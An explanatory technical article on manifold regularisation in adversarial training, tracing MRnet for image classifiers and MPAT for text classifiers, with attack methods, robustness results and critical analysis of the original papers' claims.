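# Manifold regularisation in adversarial training: penalising the distance between hidden activations of clean and perturbed inputs

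## Adversarial examples, hidden layers and the data manifold

Manifold regularisation in adversarial training is a method for making neural networks harder to fool. An attacker can compute a change to an image that is too small for a person to notice but makes a classifier give a wrong answer. The method adds a term to the loss, the number that training reduces. This term grows with the distance between the values inside the network for an original input and those for an altered copy. *Manifold Regularized Deep Neural Networks using Adversarial Examples* (Lee, Choi and Yoon, 2015) proposed the method for image classifiers, and later researchers applied the idea to text classifiers and language models. The goal is for the network to resist attack without losing accuracy on ordinary inputs.

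### Layers and hidden activations

A neural network is a chain of simple functions called layers. The input x is a list of numbers; for an image, these are the brightness values of each pixel in red, green and blue. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each entry and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. In the notation of Jin and Rinard (2020), in *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks*, the chain starts with z₀ = x and continues with

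zᵢ = σ(Aᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where Aᵢ holds the weights of layer i, bᵢ holds its constants, and σ is usually the rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer leaves out σ and produces one score per class. These scores are the logits, and the class with the highest one is the network's answer. The vectors zᵢ in between are the hidden activations, also known as representations. Write h(x) for the hidden activations of some chosen layer on the input x.

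Training adjusts the network's weights, θ. For an input x with correct label y, the loss L(θ, x, y) is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is the direction of steepest increase, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

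### Attacks that follow the gradient

An attacker can keep the weights fixed and take the gradient with respect to the input instead. Moving the pixels along it raises the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack of one line, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Every value in the image moves up or down by ε, the perturbation size, according to the sign of its gradient. ε limits the largest change to any single value, which is called the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation and written ‖·‖∞. An adversarial example is an x′ within this limit that the network misclassifies although it classified x correctly. Lee and colleagues reproduce the best-known case, in which a network labels a photograph of a panda a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after a change invisible to people.

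Changes this small matter because they add up. A unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If it has n inputs and its weights have an average size of m, shifting every input by ε in the direction that increases the sum raises it by εmn. The possible shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even when the limit on each pixel stays the same. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changing each by 0.007 (the size in the panda example) can move the sum by about a thousand times m. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that ordinary linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to produce adversarial examples.

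Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The most common test setting allows each value to change by up to 8, or 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 3% of the range. Most experiments at this setting use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes.

FGSM takes one step and treats the loss as if it were a straight slope. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, computes a new gradient at each, and moves the image back inside the limit whenever a step has left it:

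xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection back to the nearest permitted image. Despite the name projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack increases the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

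### Adversarial training and what it costs

Adversarial training means training on adversarial examples generated against the network as it learns. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images instead of the originals, and E is the average over the data. Robustness depends heavily on how well the inner search works. When Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples at a large ε, the network overfitted to that narrow set of perturbations and had no resistance to PGD.

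Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation size. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with normal training. After adversarial training with a perturbation size of 8/255, its clean accuracy was 87.3%, and its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps.

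As those last figures show, robust accuracy depends on the attack, and a measured value is only an upper limit on the accuracy under a better attack. A badly tuned attack therefore makes a defence look too good. To avoid this, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. It runs four attacks on every input. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size and maximise different losses. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients, which helps against gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but gradients don't help an attacker find them. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

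Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published defences without random components. It lowered the reported robust accuracy of all but one, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%, while a model from Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. Robust accuracy measured only with FGSM or a short PGD run may therefore be too high.

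Adversarially trained models still lose clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared each of the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, with a normally trained model of the same or a similar architecture.

| Test set and perturbation size | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap to matched normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
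| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −17.47 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 points |

(In the ℓ2 row, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and ImageNet consists of larger photographs.) Bunzel had to use the accuracy of a related architecture for about half of the models. With exact matches only, the gap is 7.92 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 13.96 on CIFAR-100. Only two robust models beat their matched baseline, each by about 0.4 points. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best normal model reaches 99.5% on clean images. The trade-off has therefore shrunk for the top-ranked models but remains, so a penalty that added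 robustness without reducing clean accuracy would be useful.

### The manifold hypothesis

The case for such a penalty starts from the manifold hypothesis. As formulated in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013), it is that high-dimensional data tend to lie near a low-dimensional manifold. A manifold is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional counterpart that looks flat from close up. For example, photographs of a cup on a turntable each contain thousands of pixel values, but the turntable's angle determines them all, so the photographs lie on a closed curve in the space of all possible images.

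*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) provides some quite direct evidence for images. It estimates how many dimensions image collections occupy from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. On a surface of dimension d, the number of points within a radius r grows like r to the power d, so the spacing of the neighbours gives an estimate of d. The estimates for ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 values each, ranged from 26 to 43 dimensions, depending on how many neighbours the calculation used. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values per image, they ranged from 13 to 26. For artificial images that a generator had produced from ten free numbers, the estimates settled near ten. However, the method gives a number for any set of points, whether or not they come from a manifold, and Pope and colleagues acknowledge that nobody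 can be sure real images do.

A single manifold is probably too simple a model of image data. It would have the same dimension everywhere, and a handwritten 8 plausibly varies in more ways than a handwritten 1. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) proposed several manifolds of different dimensions. They trained one image generator per class and compared the set with a single generator on the same computing budget. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the separate generators improved a standard error score from 19.1 to 13.5, whereas splitting the data at random worsened it to 23.7. CIFAR-100 was an exception, which they attributed to too few images per class. Dimension estimates also differed widely between classes in five of six collections. The case for a single manifold is weaker still for text. *Revisiting Anisotropy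 in Language Transformers* (2026) cites findings by Robinson and colleagues that the vectors language models use for words and word fragments often do not fit a single smooth manifold, and assumes one only within small neighbourhoods of meaning.

*Almost-Isometric Embeddings of Graphs into Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) proves that any finite set of points, with any distances between them, fits almost without distortion on some smooth two-dimensional surface, if the surface can be as intricate as the data require. The hypothesis that data lie on a low-dimensional smooth manifold therefore excludes almost nothing unless it also limits how large and how sharply bent the manifold may be. Fefferman and colleagues included such limits in their test.

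Belkin, Niyogi and Sindhwani (2006), in *Manifold Regularization*, turned the hypothesis into a training penalty. They assumed that inputs close together along the manifold have similar label probabilities, so a good function f should vary little along it. Their penalty is ∫‖∇ᴍf(x)‖² dP(x), the squared slope of f along the manifold M, averaged over the data distribution P. Since the manifold is unknown, they replaced the integral with a weighted sum of squared differences (f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ))² over pairs of data points, with weights taken from a graph that links neighbouring points. They also kept a second penalty on how much f varies over the whole input space, partly because the manifold assumption might not hold.

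### The common template

The activation penalty keeps the squared difference from that sum and replaces what goes into it. Hidden activations stand in for the output f, and an altered copy of x stands in for a neighbouring data point. Nearly all later versions fit one template:

total loss = classification loss + λ · distance(h(x), h(x′))

Here λ is the penalty weight. In Jin and Rinard's terms, a classifier is robust at x exactly when it classifies x correctly and is stable there, meaning that it gives the same answer for every permitted x′. The classification loss encourages correctness, and the penalty encourages stability. But the penalty is stricter than stability requires, since two inputs can have quite different activations and still receive the same label. Removing these harmless differences may use capacity that the network needs to distinguish classes, which could lower clean accuracy.

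The template leaves five choices open, including which layer's activations to compare. Lee and colleagues used the last hidden layer, while Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, got their best results with several late layers.

Another design choice is the distance measure. The older option is half the squared Euclidean distance. A network can cut this penalty to a quarter without changing its outputs by halving all the activations in its last hidden layer and doubling the weights that follow. Cosine distance, which Waseda and colleagues used, depends only on the angle between the two vectors, so this rescaling does not change it.

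The altered input x′ can come from FGSM, PGD, random noise or, for text, a paraphrase. Random noise takes little compute to generate but tends to miss the harmful directions. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit classifiers on two kinds of random noise instead of adversarial examples, FGSM still caused errors on 86.2% and 90.4% of the images, against 17.9% after adversarial training. Even a strong attack produces only one x′ at a time, usually one that raises the classification loss. A small penalty at that point does not guarantee a small distance at other points within the perturbation limit.

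It also matters whether training pulls both activations towards each other or uses a stop-gradient to treat the clean one as a fixed target and move only the perturbed one. Waseda and colleagues set the penalty weight λ to 30 for a smaller network and 100 for a larger one. These values do not carry over to a penalty that uses another distance, because squared distance grows with the size and number of the activations, while cosine distance never exceeds 2.

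The template's penalty measures how far apart two activations are, but nothing in the template measures how far either is from a manifold. The penalty would be zero if the two activations coincided, even far from those of any real data, and it could be large if both lay exactly on the manifold but far apart. Lee and colleagues simply "regard" the last hidden layer's activations as a manifold representation, and Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MPAT*, a method for text classifiers, assume that the same layer represents the manifold "approximately".

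The two groups describe x′ differently. For Lee and colleagues, an adversarial example is already a close neighbour of x on the manifold, and the penalty preserves that closeness inside the network. Zhang and colleagues added the penalty to encourage altered texts to lie on the manifold of the originals. But changing the weights changes only the activations that the network computes for a text, so it cannot move the text itself onto the manifold. The word "manifold" in the names of these methods therefore describes their motivation, and testing that motivation requires a separate measurement of whether adversarial examples lie off the data manifold.

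## MRnet, 2015: the first version, on small images

Lee and colleagues called their method manifold regularized networks, or MRnet. It grew out of earlier attempts to combine neural networks with manifold learning, which pulled together the hidden activations of pairs of training images with the same label and pushed apart those of pairs with different labels. But among images with thousands of pixel values, even the two nearest training images usually have little in common, so comparing them gives little information about the manifold around either one. MRnet instead creates closer neighbours by perturbing each training image.

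### The objective

The loss has three parts:

J = L(θ, x, y) + μ · Ω(θ) + λ · Φ(x, x′)

L is the cross-entropy on the clean images. Ω is weight decay, the sum of the squared weights, which most networks of the time already used to keep weights small. Φ is the activation penalty, averaged over the training images:

Φ(x, x′) = ½ ‖a − a′‖²

Here a and a′ are the last hidden layer's activations for the clean image and the perturbed one. (Lee and colleagues write λₘ for the penalty weight and λ for the multiplier of the weight decay, which is μ here.)

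MRnet computes its classification loss only on the clean images. In the adversarial training of Goodfellow and colleagues, the clean and perturbed images each contribute half of the classification loss, so the network has to label both correctly. For the perturbed image, MRnet only has to produce activations similar to those of the clean one. If the activations are identical, so are the logits, because the final layer computes them from those activations alone. The perturbed image then gets the same label as the clean one, even if that label is wrong.

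Lee and colleagues argued that a separate term was needed because the gradient of the classification loss may vanish when training sums the contributions of clean and adversarial images. This could happen once the network is confident about both, since the gradient of the cross-entropy approaches zero as the probability of the correct class approaches one. The squared distance still has a gradient whenever the activations differ. The argument is plausible, but they did not measure whether the gradients vanished in practice.

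The perturbed image comes from a single step along the gradient:

x′ = x + β · ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₂

Dividing the gradient by its length gives a vector of length one, so x′ always lies a distance β from x. Lee and colleagues call this a constant-norm perturbation. It shifts each pixel in proportion to its gradient, whereas FGSM shifts every pixel by the same amount. Lee and colleagues tried both methods and found no significant difference.

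### One training step

Each update uses a batch of 100 images and goes through four stages.

1. The network processes the clean images and stores the activations of every layer, including a.
2. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients layer by layer from the output backwards, carries the gradient of the classification loss down to the first layer. It then goes one stage further than usual, to the pixels, which gives ∇ₓL and therefore x′.
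3. The network processes x′ with the same weights, which gives a′.
4. The gradient of the penalty flows back through both copies of the network.

In the fourth stage, the error terms at the last hidden layer are equal and opposite:

δ₁ = a − a′ (clean copy)

δ₂ = a′ − a (perturbed copy)

Each error travels down through its own copy. At every layer, backpropagation sets the error to zero for units that the rectifier had switched off, then multiplies by the weights to reach the layer below. The gradient for a layer's weights is the sum of the two copies' contributions, since both use the same weights. If the copies had identical activations in every layer, these contributions would cancel and the penalty would change nothing. (The rule that Lee and colleagues print for passing errors from one layer to the next leaves out the rectifier's derivative. Backpropagation needs it at every layer, so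 this is probably a slip in the notation.)

These equations treat x′ as a fixed input, although it depends on the weights through ∇ₓL. Training therefore ignores how the attack would change as the weights change. Goodfellow and colleagues had pointed out that training could account for this if the perturbation were made from the scaled gradient instead of its sign. When they tried this, however, it regularised the network much less than FGSM did.

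Each training step takes two forward passes and at least two backward passes, so it requires at least twice as much computation as an ordinary training step. Adversarial training with seven-step PGD requires about eight times as much as ordinary training.

Lee and colleagues first trained an ordinary network for a number of iterations before applying the penalty, because "an adversarial perturbation at the beginning of training is meaningless". The initial weights are random, so the gradient with respect to the pixels is unrelated to what distinguishes a cat from a ship. Pulling activations together along that direction would teach the network nothing useful. Applying the penalty early may also push the network towards giving every image the same activations, since this makes the penalty zero and the classification loss has not yet separated the classes.

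They reported no comparison of different starting times. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) made this comparison in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, for one-step adversarial training without an activation penalty. They trained ImageNet classifiers for about 150,000 iterations and introduced adversarial examples after 0, 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 iterations. Clean accuracy varied by no more than 0.2 percentage points, but the longer delays lowered accuracy on strongly perturbed images by up to 4 points. A short delay is probably harmless for MRnet too, though a long one may leave the network too little time to adapt.

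### A two-unit example

Suppose the last hidden layer has only two units. The clean image produces a = (1.0, 0.2) and the perturbed one a′ = (0.6, 0.8). The difference a − a′ is (0.4, −0.6), so the penalty is

½ (0.4² + 0.6²) = ½ (0.16 + 0.36) = 0.26

The gradient of the penalty is (0.4, −0.6) with respect to a and (−0.4, 0.6) with respect to a′. With λ = 1 and a step size of 0.5, moving each activation against its gradient gives

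a → (1.0, 0.2) − 0.5 · (0.4, −0.6) = (0.8, 0.5)

a′ → (0.6, 0.8) − 0.5 · (−0.4, 0.6) = (0.8, 0.5)

They meet at the midpoint and the penalty falls to zero. The clean activation has moved just as far as the perturbed one.

Suppose the network chooses the correct class when the first unit is larger than the second. Before the step, it classified the clean image correctly by a margin of 0.8 and misclassified the perturbed image by 0.2. Afterwards it classifies both correctly by 0.3, so the clean image has lost more than half of its margin. If a stronger attack had moved a′ to (0.2, 1.4), the midpoint would have been (0.6, 0.8), and the network would now misclassify both images.

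Real training changes the shared weights, so the activations don't move independently along these straight lines. The classification loss also pulls the clean activation back towards the correct answer. λ sets the balance between this pull and the penalty's, and its suitable value depends on the scale of the activations. Waseda and colleagues later used a stop-gradient, which removes the penalty's pull on the clean activation.

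### Choosing the perturbation size

If β is too large, x′ may belong to another class, and the penalty would then train the network to confuse the two. If β is too small, a and a′ hardly differ and the penalty has little effect. To choose β, Lee and colleagues plotted a histogram of the pairwise distances between training images in each collection and recommended a value in the range of the smallest distances between images of the same class. A perturbed copy is then about as close to its original as the most similar real images of that class are to each other.

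This gave β = 2 for MNIST and 200 for both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house-number digits cut from street photographs. The difference mostly reflects the scale of the inputs. Lee and colleagues preprocessed the colour images to even out brightness and contrast, so 200 is a distance between preprocessed images and does not translate directly into a limit such as 8/255. If MNIST pixel values run from 0 to 1, the FGSM perturbation of 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used on these digits has a Euclidean length of 0.25 · √784 = 7, which is more than three times as long as MRnet's.

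The rule is a sensible starting point, but it uses distances within a class, whereas whether x′ keeps its class depends on how close x is to images of other classes. A single near-duplicate in the collection could also push the smallest distance almost to zero. Lee and colleagues also inspected images at several perturbation sizes and kept to a range that left the class recognisable, which seems to be how they dealt with these problems.

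### Accuracy on clean images

Lee and colleagues trained every network ten times. They combined MRnet with dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network does not rely too much on any of them. They compared this combination with dropout alone, batch normalisation (which rescales each layer's values using the averages of the current batch) and weight decay alone. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of clean accuracy over the ten runs. The MNIST networks had two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across the whole image, and the others had three. All had two fully connected layers on top.

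| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRnet with dropout | 99.536 ± 0.045% | 89.835 ± 0.224% | 97.327 ± 0.048% |
| Dropout | 99.482 ± 0.053% | 89.097 ± 0.240% | 97.058 ± 0.086% |
| Batch normalisation | 99.465 ± 0.051% | 89.032 ± 0.214% | 97.111 ± 0.047% |
| Weight decay only | 99.364 ± 0.055% | 88.259 ± 0.225% | 96.897 ± 0.058% |

MRnet had the highest accuracy on all three datasets. On MNIST, it correctly classified about five more images out of 10,000 than dropout. Its leads on CIFAR-10 (0.74 percentage points) and SVHN (0.27 points) are about three times the standard deviation of a single run, so with ten runs each they are very unlikely to be due to chance. In a simpler MNIST network without convolutional layers, MRnet reached 98.848%, compared with 98.720% for dropout and 98.800% for DropConnect, which switches off connections instead of units.

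But these baselines were trained without adversarial examples, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the activation penalty from that of training on adversarial examples. A fairer baseline would be plain adversarial training with the same architecture, which the tables do not include.

In Lee and colleagues' own tables, MRnet's mean accuracy is below the best earlier result on all three collections, although they also claimed to improve on those results. On MNIST the best earlier figure was 99.55%, slightly above MRnet's mean, and only MRnet's best single run (99.58%) beat it. For the other two collections they used a larger network with a fourth convolutional layer. It averaged 91.182% on CIFAR-10, against 91.19% for an earlier design called Network in Network. On SVHN it averaged 97.521%, below three earlier methods, the best of which reached 97.77%. The fourth layer raised MRnet's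 CIFAR-10 accuracy by 1.35 points, nearly twice its gain over dropout, and the tables contain no dropout-only network of that size.

Jin and Rinard credit MRnet with improving standard test accuracy, and it did so relative to dropout. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, but Kurakin and colleagues suggested that it can raise accuracy on small datasets because it acts as a regulariser, reducing the overfitting that is the main problem there. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen such a gain on MNIST, where the error rate fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. On ImageNet, where networks struggle to fit even the training images, Kurakin and colleagues saw clean accuracy fall from 78.4% to 77.6%.

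The strength of the attack also matters. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network on the same dataset, CIFAR-10, against PGD, it lost about eight points of accuracy on clean images. MRnet's small gain therefore comes from a setting in which a mild one-step perturbation reduces overfitting. It does not show that an activation penalty can prevent the loss of accuracy from training against a strong attack.

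### What happened to the activations

The penalty reduced the distance ‖a − a′‖ to 3.57 during training, lower than in a network without the penalty. The layer has 1,024 units, so the typical difference per unit is √(3.57² / 1,024) ≈ 0.11. Activations in this layer ranged from 0 to 2.74. Lee and colleagues concluded that the network maps clean and perturbed images to very close regions.

However, an average over 1,024 units can hide large differences in a few of them. If the whole difference were in ten units, each would differ by 1.13, or 41% of the range, which might well change the predicted label. A better comparison would be the distance from a to the nearest activation that gets a different label.

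The distance between clean and perturbed activations can also shrink because the activations themselves do. In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) trained a digit classifier with a similar penalty and plotted the activations of a two-unit layer. The clean and perturbed activations moved closer together, but all activations also shrank towards zero. Na et al. warned that a heavier penalty would eventually make the classes overlap.

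Lee and colleagues did check whether the classes had become easier to tell apart, using the clean CIFAR-10 test images. One of their measures was the Dunn index, which divides the smallest distance between two classes by the largest distance within any class. It rose from 0.0297 without the penalty to 0.0433 with it. They reported this as "31.45% improved contrast", but the increase is

(0.0433 − 0.0297) / 0.0297 = 45.8%

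Dividing the same difference by the new value, 0.0433, gives 31.4%, so they evidently used the wrong denominator and understated their own result.

Even the larger percentage means little, because at 0.0433 the narrowest gap between classes is still only about 4% of the width of the most spread-out class. The index also depends entirely on extremes, so a few unusual images can change it. The other measure, the silhouette coefficient, uses every image. It compares each image's average distance to its own class with its average distance to the nearest other class. The average coefficient did not differ significantly with and without the penalty. The penalty may have pulled in a few outliers, but the typical image was no better separated from other classes. This is unsurprising, since nothing in the penalty pushes different classes apart.

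### Robustness under attack

Lee and colleagues wrote that MRnet is "more resilient to adversarial examples", but they reported no accuracy under attack, not even under the one-step attack that they trained with. Their only evidence is the shorter distance between activations, which does not show how many perturbed images the network still classifies correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues had already measured this for their adversarially trained digit classifier, using both FGSM and examples made for the original network. The latter caused an error rate of 19.6%.

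A one-step test would not have been conclusive either. Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet classifier, trained on one-step attacks, kept 73.9% accuracy under a one-step attack of 16/255, but only 1.5% under an iterative attack of the same size. A network can also lose its resistance suddenly during training. *SORA* (2026) describes this effect, called catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD drops to zero within a few epochs (passes through the training data) while accuracy under FGSM rises quickly.

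MRnet may have escaped that collapse because it limits the Euclidean length of its perturbations. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) trained CIFAR-10 networks on one-step perturbations, limiting either the change to each pixel or the Euclidean length. Robustness collapsed under the per-pixel limit but remained stable under the Euclidean one, although the network then gained only limited resistance to attacks that may change every pixel by the full amount. These networks were trained to classify the perturbed images and MRnet was not, so the result applies only loosely to MRnet.

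Na and colleagues came closest to running the missing experiment. They penalised the squared distance between activations just before the final layer and, in one variant, let both activations move, as MRnet does. Unlike MRnet, they also included the adversarial images in the classification loss, so their baseline was one-step adversarial training without the penalty. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, the penalty raised accuracy under an iterative version of FGSM from 60.2% to 88.5%, while clean accuracy fell only from 99.6% to 99.5%. This is good evidence that an activation penalty can improve robustness on simple images, including against a stronger attack than the one used in training.

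The benefit was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where Na and colleagues reported results for a 110-layer network trained with the variant that keeps the clean activation fixed. Under the iterative attack at 4/255, half the usual limit, the penalty raised accuracy from 9.2% to 20.9%, and clean accuracy stayed at 92.3%. At 16/255, a 20-layer network with the same penalty classified 91.7% of images correctly under FGSM and none under the iterative attack.

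## MPAT, 2024: the same penalty for text classifiers

MRnet's perturbation works because a pixel value can change by any small amount, which a word can't. A text classifier looks up a vector for each word, called its embedding, and an attacker could follow the gradient with respect to those vectors. But a small step along that gradient usually ends at a point that isn't any word's embedding, and the attacker has to submit actual text.

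### Small changes to a text

Attackers therefore edit the text itself. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts these edits into three levels. At the character level, attackers may replace a letter with a lookalike from another alphabet. At the word level, they usually swap in synonyms. At the sentence level, they rewrite the whole text. For example, a hate-speech detector flagged "I want to kill you" but passed "I would love to send you to heaven today".

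A "small" change to a text is one that keeps its meaning. For word-level attacks, *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) gives each word a set of synonyms, which are the words with the nearest embeddings. The attacker may keep each word or replace it with any member of its set. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five synonyms, there are 6²⁰ permitted texts, or about 3.7 million billion. Searching them for one that the network misclassifies takes far longer than one gradient step, so adversarial training on text is slow.

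Synonym sets also don't reliably preserve meaning. Hou and colleagues found that 56.5% of their own word-level attacks changed the sentence's meaning, according to *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025). Researchers usually add further limits. In *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Nguyen and Luu (2022) attacked film-review classifiers by changing at most 10% of the words in each review, and a separate model had to score the altered review at least 0.84 for similarity to the original.

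### How MPAT builds its training texts

MPAT stands for malicious perturbation based adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues call edits to the words "malicious" perturbations and small shifts of the embeddings "benign" ones, and they train on both together. For each training text x, MPAT first builds a set of altered texts:

1. A parser splits x into nested phrases, such as the noun phrase "This movie".
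2. A paraphrasing model rewrites one phrase at a time, and MPAT puts each result back into the otherwise unchanged text.
3. A filter discards every paraphrase with a higher perplexity than x. Perplexity is high when a language model assigns a text a low probability, often because the grammar is wrong.
4. In each remaining text, MPAT picks 35% of the words at random and replaces each with a random synonym from WordNet, a database of English word meanings.

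The set also includes the original x. Each time training reaches x, it replaces x with a text x′ drawn at random from the set.

These texts are random rewrites that the classifier may well classify correctly, although Zhang and colleagues call them adversarial examples. No step in generating them uses the classifier's loss or gradient. The published algorithm runs the perplexity filter before the synonym replacement, so it doesn't check the fluency of the final text, and it doesn't check meaning at any stage. By contrast, *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), which trains safety classifiers to score paraphrases consistently, uses a language model to judge each paraphrase and keeps only those that preserve the meaning. MPAT also replaces about 105 words in a 300-word review, while Nguyen and Luu's limit would allow an attacker to replace 30.

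MPAT then adds a continuous perturbation δ to the embeddings of x′. This one does follow the gradient:

δ ← clip(δ + ε · sign(∇L), −ε, ε)

Training takes three such steps on each batch, each as large as the limit ε, which is 0.0005. If the clipping applies to each entry separately, every entry of δ is always −ε, 0 or ε, so the search is rather coarse. MPAT updates the weights at each of the three steps and makes a third as many passes through the data, so δ adds little computation to training.

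### What the penalty can change

The objective is

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of { L(θ, x′ + δ, y) + λ · G(x, x′) } ]

G is MRnet's penalty, ½ ‖a − a′‖², applied to the last hidden layer. MRnet learned labels only from clean images, whereas MPAT learns them from x′ + δ. The clean text is used only in the penalty, unless the random draw picks x itself, in which case the penalty is zero.

Zhang and colleagues meant the penalty to keep perturbed examples on the "semantic manifold" of the originals, but it has no influence on which examples training uses. G does not contain δ, so it is a constant in the inner maximisation and can move outside it:

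max over δ of { L(θ, x′ + δ, y) + λ · G(x, x′) } = λ · G(x, x′) + max over δ of L(θ, x′ + δ, y)

For given weights, the worst δ does not depend on λ. The paper's update rules are consistent with this, since they compute the gradient for δ from L alone and the gradient for the weights from L and λG. The penalty also cannot influence x′, because a random draw fixes x′ before the network computes any loss.

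In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an attack rewrote "US election" as "uracil election". If training drew that text as x′, the penalty would pull its activations towards those of the original without changing the text itself. A defender may want this, since the classifier should recognise a news story despite such a substitution. But when a rewrite does change the meaning, the same penalty trains the network to ignore a difference that matters.

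Putting δ inside G would not fix the problem, because the inner search maximises and would then favour perturbations that push the two representations further apart. To keep δ close to the original, the search would have to subtract the distance or cap it. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) similarly constrains the search in language models. It looks for a harmful perturbation of the hidden states but limits how much that perturbation may raise the language-modelling loss, because a paraphrase that keeps the meaning seldom raises it by much. There the constraint on meaning does affect which perturbation the model trains on.

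Other defences change the input at inference time. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) interprets spell-checking and synonym substitution as ways of returning an altered text to the manifold of normal texts. Nguyen and Luu replace the embedding of the whole text. They train a generator on the embeddings of ordinary texts, so that its outputs approximate the manifold of those embeddings. For each new text, they sample several outputs and pass the one nearest to the text's embedding to the classifier, whose weights stay the same.

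### Accuracy with and without an attack

Zhang and colleagues tested MPAT on three datasets: IMDB (positive and negative film reviews), AG News (news stories on four topics) and SNLI (pairs of sentences, labelled by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither). They defended five kinds of classifier. The largest was BERT, a 12-layer language model pre-trained on general text. The others were a convolutional network and three recurrent networks (an LSTM, a Bi-LSTM and ESIM), which read a text word by word.

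They attacked 1,000 test texts from each dataset with three word-substitution methods. PWWS uses synonyms, TextFooler uses neighbouring words in a specially adjusted embedding space, and BERT-Attack uses words that BERT predicts from the context. For BERT, they compared MPAT with a defence that perturbs only the embeddings and with SAFER, which randomly substitutes words in many copies of the text and combines the classifier's predictions on them. The table gives accuracy under PWWS, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, in that order.

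| Training of BERT | IMDB | AG News | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 59.4 / 43.7 / 11.2% | 71.8 / 62.6 / 25.8% | 71.3 / 58.5 / 24.7% |
| Embedding perturbations only | 69.3 / 84.1 / 34.7% | 83.1 / 85.3 / 61.7% | 61.4 / 68.5 / 22.7% |
| SAFER | 74.2 / 84.9 / 26.5% | 88.9 / 90.1 / 40.1% | 74.1 / 72.8 / 69.1% |
| MPAT | 84.9 / 86.0 / 79.6% | 89.2 / 88.1 / 81.5% | 87.7 / 82.7 / 78.3% |

MPAT led in eight of the nine comparisons, and its lead was largest under BERT-Attack. It also had higher clean test accuracy than the undefended classifier in nine out of ten cases. For BERT the gains were 0.6 percentage points on IMDB, 0.3 on AG News and 0.2 on SNLI. The exception was ESIM, which lost 0.7 points.

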